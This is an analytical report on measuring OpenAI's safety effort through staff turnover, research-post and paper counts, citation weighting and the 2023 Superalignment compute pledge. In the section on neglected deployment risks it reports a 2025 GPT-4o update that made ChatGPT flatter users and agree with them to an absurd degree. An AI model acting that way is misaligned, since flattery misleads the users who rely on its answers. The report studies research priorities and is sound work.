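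### Comparing exits with ordinary turnover

Some safety staff would leave OpenAI even if it treated them very well. Comparing their departure rate with that of other employees would be useful, but OpenAI does not publish a rate for other employees. An assumed rate, such as 15% in a normal year, still helps to distinguish ordinary turnover from unusual departures.

At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about three people between January and August 2024. By Kokotajlo's count, the group lost 14. Even if normal turnover were 30% a year, the expected loss would be six, so ordinary turnover can't plausibly explain the departures unless his count is badly wrong. Friends and close colleagues tend to leave together, especially after their managers resign, which makes a cluster of exits less surprising than 14 independent decisions. But at least one of those managers, Leike, resigned in protest over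 priorities.

Between July and October 2026, the press named eight people who had left posts in safety or related areas: Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers. If all eight were among Kolter's figure of 200 safety staff, 4% left in four months. At a normal turnover rate of 15% a year, about ten would have left in that time. Reporters no doubt missed some junior staff, so the true loss was probably higher, but the named exits alone are not evidence that the safety staff shrank.

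The comparison with turnover does not account for seniority. Losing the head of safety systems and the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group in the same month is worse than losing two recent graduates. However, OpenAI was replacing its management in general, not only in safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures that summer of Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. One source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

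Recruitment is the largest gap in this evidence. Researchers who resign in protest may publish essays and appear on the radio, but new hires usually get no publicity beyond an updated profile. The main exception in 2026 was the new head of preparedness, whose hiring Altman mentioned on X, so even if OpenAI had recruited 40 safety researchers that year, the public might have heard about only one.

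Safety staff grew between 2022 and 2026 despite the departures, which suggests substantial recruitment, though much of it may have been for guardrails and investigations. The exits of 2024 were concentrated in AGI safety. OpenAI could therefore have hired many people to make its current products safer while losing about half of an earlier group that worried about future ones.

### Whether the work continues elsewhere

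OpenAI has said after each closure that other teams carry on the work. Kolter said in court that this was true of some of the research, and even Kokotajlo agreed that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. So a team's closure does not always mean that its work stopped.

"Some" is vague, though. Campbell could not find a suitable post, and neither Kolter nor Kokotajlo said how many others did. Dispersed researchers also lose the protection of a manager who works only on safety. A researcher on a product team may keep the same project for a month and then drop it to help with a launch, with no announcement or change of title. But a researcher who sits with the people training a model may get a safeguard into it much sooner than one who has to write to another department.

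OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many members of each closed team still worked on safety a year later. The mission alignment team had seven people, so OpenAI could report its figure in one sentence.

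## OpenAI's research posts sorted by topic, 2016 to 2025

There are no counts of OpenAI's safety staff for much of its first decade, but its research posts go back to 2016, and anyone can sort them by subject. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) seems to be the only analysis that does so for the whole period. Finke estimated that safety's share of research posts had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. The evidence for a rise at OpenAI is thin, and even a real rise could have come from OpenAI keeping more of its capability research secret.

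According to Finke, people in AI safety generally think Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to safety. They rank Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines joint second, followed by Mistral, Meta and xAI, and then the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Finke tested this ranking only for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which keep convenient public lists of their research. Finke thinks the safety share should be very high, and so had no obvious motive to flatter any of the three.

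| Company | Items | Period | Kind of item | Safety share over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 | 2016–2025 | Blog posts | Rising |
| Anthropic | 86 | 2021–2025 | Blog posts | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | 233 | From 2023 | Papers | Rising slightly |

### How the study worked

Finke's software collected the title and date of each item. Google's Gemini Flash 3, a language model, then used only the title to estimate the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities, or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no.

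The rounding loses some information. If Gemini gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 35% capabilities and 20% something else, safety is the most likely topic, but the post still doesn't count as safety. Three such posts would add nothing to the safety total, although by Gemini's estimates at least one of them is probably about safety. Finke's description of the method also doesn't define the three topics, so the results don't exactly match either the broad or the narrow definition of safety.

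The last step uses the yes-or-no labels to estimate how the share of safety posts changed over time. Finke assumed that the share changes continuously and fitted a spline for each company, in this case a line made of straight segments joined end to end. The line's height at any date is the estimated probability that a post from that date concerns safety. Dividing each year's safety posts by all its posts would be simpler, but in a year with five posts, a single post would change the share by 20 percentage points. Finke drew a 90% confidence interval around each line, calculated so that it should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

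A spline estimates each year's share partly from the years on either side, so its intervals can be narrower than those for single years. However, it also smooths over sudden changes. If OpenAI began to write about different things soon after it released ChatGPT, the line would spread that change over a longer period. The line is also least certain at its two ends, which have neighbours on one side only, and the ends matter a great deal for judging whether a share rose between 2016 and 2025.

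### What Finke found

Finke plots the yearly shares as curves without listing the percentages. OpenAI's share trends upward, and Finke concluded that the company "seems comparatively much better than it is credited for". Finke thought the rise was to be expected, because a company whose models were becoming more powerful would rationally do more safety work. Finke acknowledged that critics might call some of OpenAI's work derivative of Anthropic's.

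Surprisingly, Finke saw a "very robust downwards trend" at Anthropic and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023. Finke also suggested, more charitably, that Anthropic may have kept its safety share constant while the staff behind products such as the coding tool Claude Code began to post more. At DeepMind the share rose slightly, and Finke was struck by how many of the papers dealt with applications and experimental capabilities. Safety researchers there had told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

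Finke cautioned that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The caution is fair, but two companies' posts may well differ even where their intervals overlap a little. When two 90% intervals of equal width just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The trend within a single company is a separate matter, and for OpenAI it rests on very few posts.

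### The small sample

Fifty-nine posts over ten years is about six a year. Suppose that in a fairly busy year OpenAI published ten posts and four of them concerned safety. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a share when the sample is small, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.4), n is the number of posts (10), and z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. The interval runs from about 19% to 65%. In an average year, with two safety posts out of six, it would run from 12% to 65%. Under either range, the company could be devoting a fifth of its posts to safety or well over half.

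Pooling the years helps, but not enough to establish a trend. If 9 of the first 30 posts and 13 of the last 29 concerned safety, the share would have risen from 30% to 45%, but the 90% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 35. OpenAI could therefore have increased the share by half without this sample reliably distinguishing that from no change. Finke would need about 260 posts from a single year to estimate that year's share to within five points.

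Finke wants to infer OpenAI's priorities from its posts, but which of the few posts fall in a given year depends partly on luck, such as whether a project finished in December or January. The yearly counts are therefore uncertain as a measure of priorities, even though a complete set of posts has no sampling error as a record of what OpenAI posted.

The set of 59 posts is almost certainly incomplete. The *Safety* page of OpenAI's newsroom shows nine items from 7 October to 9 November 2026 before the reader loads more. Even if OpenAI used to post far less often, 59 is a very low total for a decade. If the software missed older posts or whole sections of the site, the posts it found are not a random sample, and the confidence intervals don't account for that.

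Studies of academic research have much larger samples. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures the share of safety research among 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One of them, NeurIPS, accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, enough to estimate a share of 40% to within about one point. A field-wide series would also give a useful baseline for OpenAI, because a rise in its safety posts means less if all AI researchers were turning to safety at the same time.

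### Titles and missing posts

A post's title is often not enough to identify its topic. *OpenAI Research*, an unofficial feed of the company's research index from March 2026, lists 31 posts, most with short summaries. Seven are about alignment or about understanding and monitoring models, including one on "scheming" (a model hiding its aims) and one on whether people can follow a model's written reasoning. Another seven count as safety only under a broad definition. They cover false statements by models, political bias, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour (two posts), people's emotional use of ChatGPT, and the detection of software flaws (two posts). Safety posts make up 23% of the list under the narrow definition and 45% under the broad one.

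"Introducing Aardvark", one of the posts on software flaws, describes a security tool that finds weaknesses in computer code. The title doesn't reveal the topic to readers who don't know the name. Finke treats Aardvark as alignment work and compares it with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how AI models behave, but the narrow definition would probably exclude it.

Labelling errors also tend to flatten a trend. If Gemini labelled 80% of safety posts correctly and mislabelled 10% of other posts as safety, a true rise from 10% to 50% would appear as a rise from 17% to 45%. Finke does not report checking Gemini's labels against a person's, so the real error rates are unknown. After a reader asked for the labels, Finke added them to the study's public repository, so anyone can now check them.

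OpenAI's own labels would not be a reliable way to sort its posts by topic. OpenAI labels six of the nine items on its newsroom's safety page as safety, and the other three as product, security and publication. The one labeled security is "How we detect frontier model misalignment", which most researchers would call alignment. The share of posts counted as safety would also depend on whether software collected posts from one section of the site or from all of them.

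The missing posts are a more serious problem in the Anthropic data. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work on a separate blog, which Finke had not included. The reader used Claude, Anthropic's model, to list 15 examples that did not appear on the company's main research page, and said there were many more. Suppose the main page had 30 posts in 2025, of which 12, or 40%, concerned safety. Adding ten safety posts from the alignment blog would raise the share to 22 out of 40, or 55%, which could turn a fall into a rise. Finke agreed and said a second version would have to include the blog. Until then, the downward trend at Anthropic is not good evidence that its research priorities changed.

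OpenAI has a separate alignment blog too, but leaving it out hardly affects Finke's results for the company. According to *Announcing*, a post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, the blog opened on 1 December 2025 with an introduction and two technical posts, so at most a month of its output falls within the study's period.

### Posts as a measure of effort

Finke thinks the study's biggest fault is that it counts every item equally. A blog post about a new evaluation might represent a year's work by 20 people, or a week's work by one. A similar objection, that counting papers doesn't measure their quality, came up in a discussion of the paper count by Delaney and colleagues.

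What counts as one publication also differs between companies. OpenAI seems to have a higher bar than Anthropic for a blog post, and DeepMind's list consists of papers, which need much less promotion than an item on a company's front page. Finke therefore thought that, of the three companies' shares, DeepMind's best reflected how its researchers spend their time.

A critic of the study disagreed, because DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models. A paper on protein structure or weather forecasting lowers the safety share without showing how DeepMind divides its work on advanced AI. By early 2026 the same was becoming true of OpenAI. Its research feed includes two posts on theoretical physics, one on the cost of making proteins and one on how companies use AI, all of which would lower its safety share.

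Finke suggested counting preprints (papers posted online before peer review) instead of blog posts, and weighting each by its number of authors. Weighting would help, although long author lists often include people who contributed very little. Counting preprints would allow comparisons with companies that keep no tidy list of their work, but would miss much of what companies now release. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, calls the move from journals to company posts and technical reports the "blogification" of research, according to a *Science* article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. A better count would have to include both preprints and company posts, and remove the duplicates. Finke recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which rates companies on their safety practices, as a much better version of the exercise.

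### Unpublished capability research

None of these improvements would address the critic's main objection that AI companies keep most of their capability research secret. The critic argued that the share of frontier language model work that goes to safety is what matters, and that companies publish little of their frontier work. Finke had never worked at such a company but expected successful results to come out after about six months. The critic replied that companies rarely share research that would improve frontier models, though many still publish safety work.

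The size of the error depends on how much more likely a company is to publish a safety project than a capability project. Leaving other subjects aside, the relationship is:

published safety ÷ published capability = (actual safety ÷ actual capability) × (publication rate for safety ÷ publication rate for capability)

If 40% of a company's publications concern safety, the actual share of its projects could be any of these:

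| How many times likelier the company is to publish a safety project | Safety's actual share of projects |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 12% |
| 10 times | 6% |

Safety's share of published research can also rise because a company becomes more secretive about its capability work. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects every year and always publishes half of its safety work. If it publishes 20% of its capability work at first and 5% later, safety's share of its publications rises from 22% to 53%, even though the mix of projects hasn't changed. OpenAI began with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish and later became a business with competitors, so something similar probably happened there.

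Safety's share of OpenAI's staff fell between 2022 and 2026, which makes this explanation more plausible. The decline is compatible with the rise in safety posts, because many of the new employees work in sales and product development and wouldn't be expected to publish research. But it makes the posts weaker evidence that OpenAI was moving a larger share of its people into safety.

The clearest public evidence about publication rules comes from DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the story who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers", the work behind today's language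 models, now. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

The embargo almost exactly matches the six-month delay Finke guessed, but the researcher's remark suggests that some important work will never be published, which supports the critic. Few of the affected papers come out during a new embargo's first six months, and that alone could have slightly raised DeepMind's safety share.

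Companies also hold back safety research, which would make the published share understate safety work. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several commercial reasons. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful, so a company may not want its competitors to have it. If governments tighten their rules, a company that can already comply will have an advantage over those that can't. Kokotajlo and Brundage both complained about limits on what they could publish at OpenAI. Still, capability research is usually worth more to a rival than safety research, and publishing safety work improves a company's reputation, so safety's share of published research is probably higher than its share of all research.

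OpenAI's alignment blog is likely to add to this problem in later counts. The alignment researcher who announced it had found more safety research at OpenAI than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. *Hello World*, the first post, promised "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published". If a new version of Finke's study includes the blog, OpenAI's safety share will probably jump in December 2025, even if its researchers are doing the same work as before.

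## Safety papers counted across companies

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared OpenAI's blog posts with DeepMind's papers. Two other studies counted papers, along with some research posts, for every company they covered, but neither gives a safety share for OpenAI alone. Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers but not the companies' other research, so their counts can't be turned into shares. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted both and found that about a sixth of the papers from five AI companies concerned safety or reliability. But Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote nearly nine tenths of the five companies' papers, so the average is a poor guide to OpenAI's share.

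### The 2024 study of 80 papers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the study by Delaney and colleagues in September 2024. Delaney's team wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that AI companies would do anyway, so they needed a map of safety topics rather than a measure of how much of the companies' research was about safety.

The researchers looked for papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They attributed a paper to a company if the company had published it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They included only papers on "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They searched the companies' websites by hand and wrote a program to search titles on the preprint server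 arXiv for safety-related words. They then assigned each paper to the one approach that fitted it best, using a language model as a check.

| Approach | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
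| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of several AIs interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control of AIs that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first version of the study by Delaney and colleagues included only 61 papers, covering eight approaches. A fault in their code had excluded relevant preprints, and the corrected version of 25 September included nearly a third more. The fault did not affect the search of company websites, so the missing papers were mainly ones that the companies had not put on their own sites.

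The study charts the split by company, but its text gives only Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers, 12 of 17. The 17 is probably left over from the first version, since the corrected total is 19. DeepMind and OpenAI together therefore had between five and seven. Delaney and colleagues' examples of OpenAI's work are mostly about human feedback. They include the method that taught OpenAI's models to follow instructions, and an experiment in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise superhuman AI.

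Even with clear categories, OpenAI's profile depends on how individual papers are classified. In one paper, OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. GPT-4o, which helped sort the papers, tagged this one as interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues moved it to human feedback. Either label is defensible, but when a company has only a few interpretability papers, moving one noticeably changes its profile.

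In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy complained that the study had missed about half of his company's work in the field. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he considered as good as some of the Anthropic items, and two more papers that would fit a looser definition. Delaney replied that most of the papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link from DeepMind's website, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies unequally. Anthropic's short interpretability updates did count, because Anthropic called them papers on its website. Adding all seven of Conmy's items to the original 17 would lower Anthropic's share of interpretability papers from 71% to 50%.

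Conmy also thought the human feedback category was very broad, covering almost any paper on the later stages of training that mentioned aligning a model. If so, some of OpenAI's 2022–2024 safety papers were close to ordinary product development.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. The period it covers ended two months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, so many of the OpenAI authors it includes have probably left the company. Its count of zero OpenAI papers on controlling misaligned AIs is also out of date, because OpenAI has since published posts on scheming and monitoring.

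### A broader count of 1,178 papers

Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12.5%. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They define safety and reliability research as technical or policy work that identifies or reduces harm from AI, or makes models more reliable, before or after release. This is close to the broad definition of safety and may be a little broader, because making a model more reliable does not always make it less harmful.

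Strauss and colleagues found most of their papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and omits papers that companies release only on their own websites, so they added research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, some of it from Delaney and colleagues' dataset. Because the two studies share part of their OpenAI data, any agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

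To find the safety papers, a program kept those with at least one of about two dozen words in the title or abstract, such as "safety", "bias", "control" or "evaluation". That removed about half. One of OpenAI's own language models then judged the rest and rejected around two thirds. (Strauss and colleagues name the model as o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini in different places, which would make it hard for anyone to repeat this step exactly.)

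They also adjusted the counts for authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half of the paper and half of its citations.

| | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, unadjusted | 383 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Companies, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, unadjusted | 795 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Universities, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 3,578 | 12.2% |

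Two of their tables have a row labelled "All Generative AI" that leaves out the safety papers. Dividing the companies' 383 safety papers by the 2,157 papers in that row gives 17.8% instead of the correct share, 15.1%.

The adjusted totals for each company cover all generative AI research:

| Company | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
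| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

Strauss and colleagues chart safety papers by company, apparently ordered from most papers to fewest: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Meta's figures are probably too low because they did not scrape its website. The charts give no number for topics with fewer than ten papers, so a reader can't add up OpenAI's total, but someone could calculate OpenAI's share from the code and data that Strauss and colleagues have put online.

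Strauss and colleagues counted all the research on OpenAI's website as generative AI research, whatever its subject, but counted a Google paper only if it matched their search terms. They also excluded system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models. Counting off-topic posts raises OpenAI's total and excluding system cards lowers its safety total, so a share calculated from these counts would probably understate how much of OpenAI's published work was about safety.

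They find that the companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias comes almost entirely from universities. They credit alignment research, including the Reflection team's paper on summarising text, with helping to make OpenAI's research and products prominent. They also think OpenAI has lost interest in what happens to its models after release and turned to existential risk and profitable applications. That may be right, but two of the three early OpenAI papers they cite as evidence date from 2019, before their dataset begins.

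### Neglected deployment risks

Above all, Strauss and colleagues stress that AI companies publish very little about the harm their products might do in use. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, copyright, accuracy, disclosure, and behaviour such as flattery or persuasion. Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) matched, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Six company papers dealt with behaviour, and none dealt with addiction or attachment to a chatbot.

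The gap between universities and companies varies by topic. Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but the ratio was nearly six on medicine and more than six on misinformation. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), companies published 24 papers and universities 28, so companies produced a much larger share than usual. This fits the argument that commercial incentives shape the research, because customers notice when a chatbot gives false answers.

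The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a blog post about the study, overstates the result. It says that 96% of the companies' *safety* research concerns the stage before a product's release. But the remaining 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, and many of the 67 are not safety papers. If the proportions in the study's own table hold for the companies, about 30 of their 255 safety papers, or 12%, mentioned one of these risks. The true figure is probably higher, because a medical paper counted only if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. In addition, two language models that the authors used to examine the papers on testing and evaluation classified 15–35% of them as dealing seriously with products in use.

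The blog post's main example is a spring 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT agree with users to an absurd degree. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had run no specific tests for this before release. It was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but "those efforts haven't yet become part of the deployment process". The AI Disclosures Project attributes the episode to a gap in research, but OpenAI's explanation suggests the problem was that the company had not built its related research into its release tests. A count of papers can't show whether a company uses its safety research.

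### Bibliographies of OpenAI's early years

The most useful source for OpenAI's first years is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge research organisations, so they collected about 360 papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, including OpenAI.

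The count included only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI and left out those that would probably have been written anyway. This test is stricter than the one Delaney and colleagues used, and much stricter than Strauss and colleagues' test.

By this test, OpenAI was one of the four largest contributors to technical safety research, along with DeepMind and university centres at Berkeley and Oxford. That is a good result for such a small organisation, and it is some of the best evidence that OpenAI did substantial safety work in years for which there is no count of its safety staff. The database does not count OpenAI's other research, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the company's research was on safety.

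The count of technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and OpenAI's count fell too. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop, but suggested the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and delays in hearing about recent papers as possible causes. Because the drop affected many organisations, it is not good evidence that OpenAI was cutting back on safety before Amodei's group left in December 2020.

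Judging motives is difficult, though, and a reader objected that Riedel and Deibel had relied too much on the names of organisations. They had included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out a far more cited paper that the same first author wrote that year without DeepMind co-authors. The reader also noted that work from Zico Kolter's university group was missing. Riedel answered that the included paper probably didn't belong either. He expected similar inconsistencies for OpenAI and DeepMind, because both did safety research alongside much other work.

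*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies safety research by topic rather than motive. It starts with groups of papers that cite one another and looks for those on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what people want). A topic list is easier to apply consistently, but it misses topics that emerge after it is written.

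### How the rules change the count

Suppose OpenAI publishes a study of whether its chatbot gives men and women different career advice. Strauss and colleagues would very likely include it, since ethics and bias is one of their eight safety topics. Delaney and colleagues probably would not, because unequal career advice is not a large-scale accident or misuse. But they give facial recognition that fails more often for people of colour as an example of poor robustness, so they might include the study if its abstract described the problem as a failure on unusual inputs.

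The table applies each study's stated rules to four kinds of paper.

| Paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Riedel and Deibel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias in a chatbot's advice | Probably excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Fewer hallucinations in a chatbot's answers | Included if it is about honesty | Included about half the time | Probably excluded |
| Removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model | Included | Included | Probably included |
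| Removing one person's private data from a model | Excluded | Included | Excluded |

The entry for hallucinations under Strauss and colleagues comes from their results, in which their classifier counted only 55% of the papers on accuracy as safety research. Even a broad definition therefore leaves out many of these papers. The last two rows could describe almost the same technique. Delaney and colleagues knew of AI companies' published work on erasing personal data but excluded it as less relevant to large-scale risks.

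Other databases are broader still. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable clusters of safety research. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, staff labelled a sample of papers by hand, and a model was then trained to reproduce their decisions. This method can sort a very large number of papers, but it also reproduces any quirks in the staff's labelling.

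The studies differ on affiliations as well. Take a safety paper with ten authors, three at OpenAI and seven at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. OpenAI would get these credits:

| Study | First author at OpenAI | First author at Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 1 | 0, or 1 if the paper is on OpenAI's website |
| Strauss and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Riedel and Deibel | 0.5 | 0.5 |

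Dividing credit for a paper equally among its authors seems fairest, although it assumes that they all did the same amount of work. Counting only the first author's employer ignores researchers who mostly help others, a common role for senior people at a company.

Google had two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, until they merged in 2023. Delaney and colleagues leave out Brain's papers from before the merger, while Strauss and colleagues combine DeepMind with the whole of Google. The two studies therefore count different sets of papers when they compare OpenAI with "Google DeepMind".

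### Counts since 2025

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of their study in *IEEE Access*. It covers the same 1,178 papers and has the same end date of March 2025, so it does not update the count.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. A language model read every title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety, using a fairly narrow definition that excludes fairness and hallucinations. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so OpenAI could have raised its own safety share several times over in that period without outpacing the field.

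OpenAI researchers appear on at least 74 of these safety papers, compared with 107 for Google DeepMind and 51 for Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues' chart seems to place Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the conference figures give a company full credit for a paper with only one co-author there, and that Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own websites without submitting it to a conference. Nobody has compared these 74 papers with a count of OpenAI's other conference papers, so the share devoted to safety is unknown.

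*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists each company's safety research by title. Its OpenAI entries include the updated Preparedness Framework and a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. A paper count could easily miss both. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of papers that Claude, Anthropic's model, has read and tagged. One reader wanted finer categories for robustness.

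### Papers per researcher

A large company can publish more safety papers than a small one while caring less about safety. Dividing the number of safety papers by the total number of researchers corrects for size and comes closer to measuring the share of research devoted to safety. Dividing by safety staff instead measures productivity, so a company that doubled both its safety team and its safety papers would get the same result even though its investment had doubled.

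OpenAI and Anthropic have almost the same number of papers in Strauss and colleagues' table. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was smaller than OpenAI for most of the period, so it would have more papers per researcher.

Even then, the result would depend heavily on how freely a company publishes. OpenAI's 64 papers over five and a quarter years come to about 12 a year. With roughly 145 researchers in mid-2022, that is about one paper a year for every 12 researchers. Academic groups publish far more per researcher. OpenAI's researchers presumably spent most of their time on models and unpublished research, so a low number of papers per researcher would mainly reflect the company's secrecy, not low productivity.

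### Weighting by citations

Citations roughly measure how much other researchers use a paper, which a count of papers doesn't. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI has 4% of the companies' papers and 15% of their citations. For safety research alone, Anthropic has the most citations and OpenAI the second most, although Google DeepMind published more safety papers than either.

Some of this advantage may come from the company's name. After controlling for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that the odds of a paper ranking in the most cited 1% were about 4.5 times higher for companies than for universities. Companies may do better research, but their papers also describe products that millions of people use, and researchers who test a model have to cite it.

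Citations also take years to build up, so weighting by them would hide a recent shift towards safety. Riedel and Deibel decided against plotting citations by year for this reason. They warned that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, and that papers on the edge of safety, such as those on self-driving cars, can dominate citation counts because they have a wider audience.

A single missing paper is a bigger problem for OpenAI. Its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that their dataset contained only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Adding the missing citations would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700 and put it well ahead of Anthropic in safety citations, because Anthropic has only 8,127 citations for all its research.

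All of that assumes the paper is about safety, which is open to dispute because it describes training from human feedback. Suppose 5,000 of OpenAI's recorded citations, or 28%, belong to safety research. Adding the missing paper would raise that share to 59% if it counts as safety research, or lower it to 16% if it counts as capability research.

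## The 2023 promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI's most specific promise about safety concerned compute, not staff or papers. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), the post announcing its Superalignment team, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. People who worked with the team have since told journalists that it never got anything close to that, and the evidence for their account is fairly strong. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because interpretations of the wording differ by a factor of 40 and the four years don't end until July 2027.

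### Why the team needed compute

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that it could be trusted, and then run it at large scale to work out how to align superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, discussed the plan in episode 24 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023). He wanted to "turn compute into alignment", so that a team with more chips would make more progress. Compute was therefore the main resource the plan needed, and a team of about 20 people could hope to use a great deal of it.

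Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that if it had been much larger, people could have doubted that OpenAI would keep the pledge and still train leading models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and possibly larger than all the others combined.

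### The wording

OpenAI did not define "secured" in its announcement. Leike told both Filan and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it meant everything the company could already use plus everything it had put in purchase orders for. Counting compute that had been ordered but not yet received makes the pledge larger. Leike's explanation, which he gave in these two interviews, doesn't cover every case. OpenAI got much of its compute through its deals with Microsoft, and if Microsoft had agreed to supply capacity for several years, it is unclear how much of that OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023.

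The cut-off date is clearer. Chips that OpenAI ordered in 2024 or later don't count. Many people missed this. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute" in its newsletter, and Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that the project would get over 20% of the company's computational resources. The South China Morning Post reported a promise of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". That mistake is easy to make because OpenAI put "over the next four years" straight after "secured to date", though the phrase presumably describes when OpenAI would dedicate the compute.

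The most serious gap is how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. According to a source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the total in the fourth. The difference depends on whether one counts chips or computing time. A chip works for years, so a team that can use 20% of the chips for four years gets four times as much computing as a team that receives 20% of one year's computing time in instalments.

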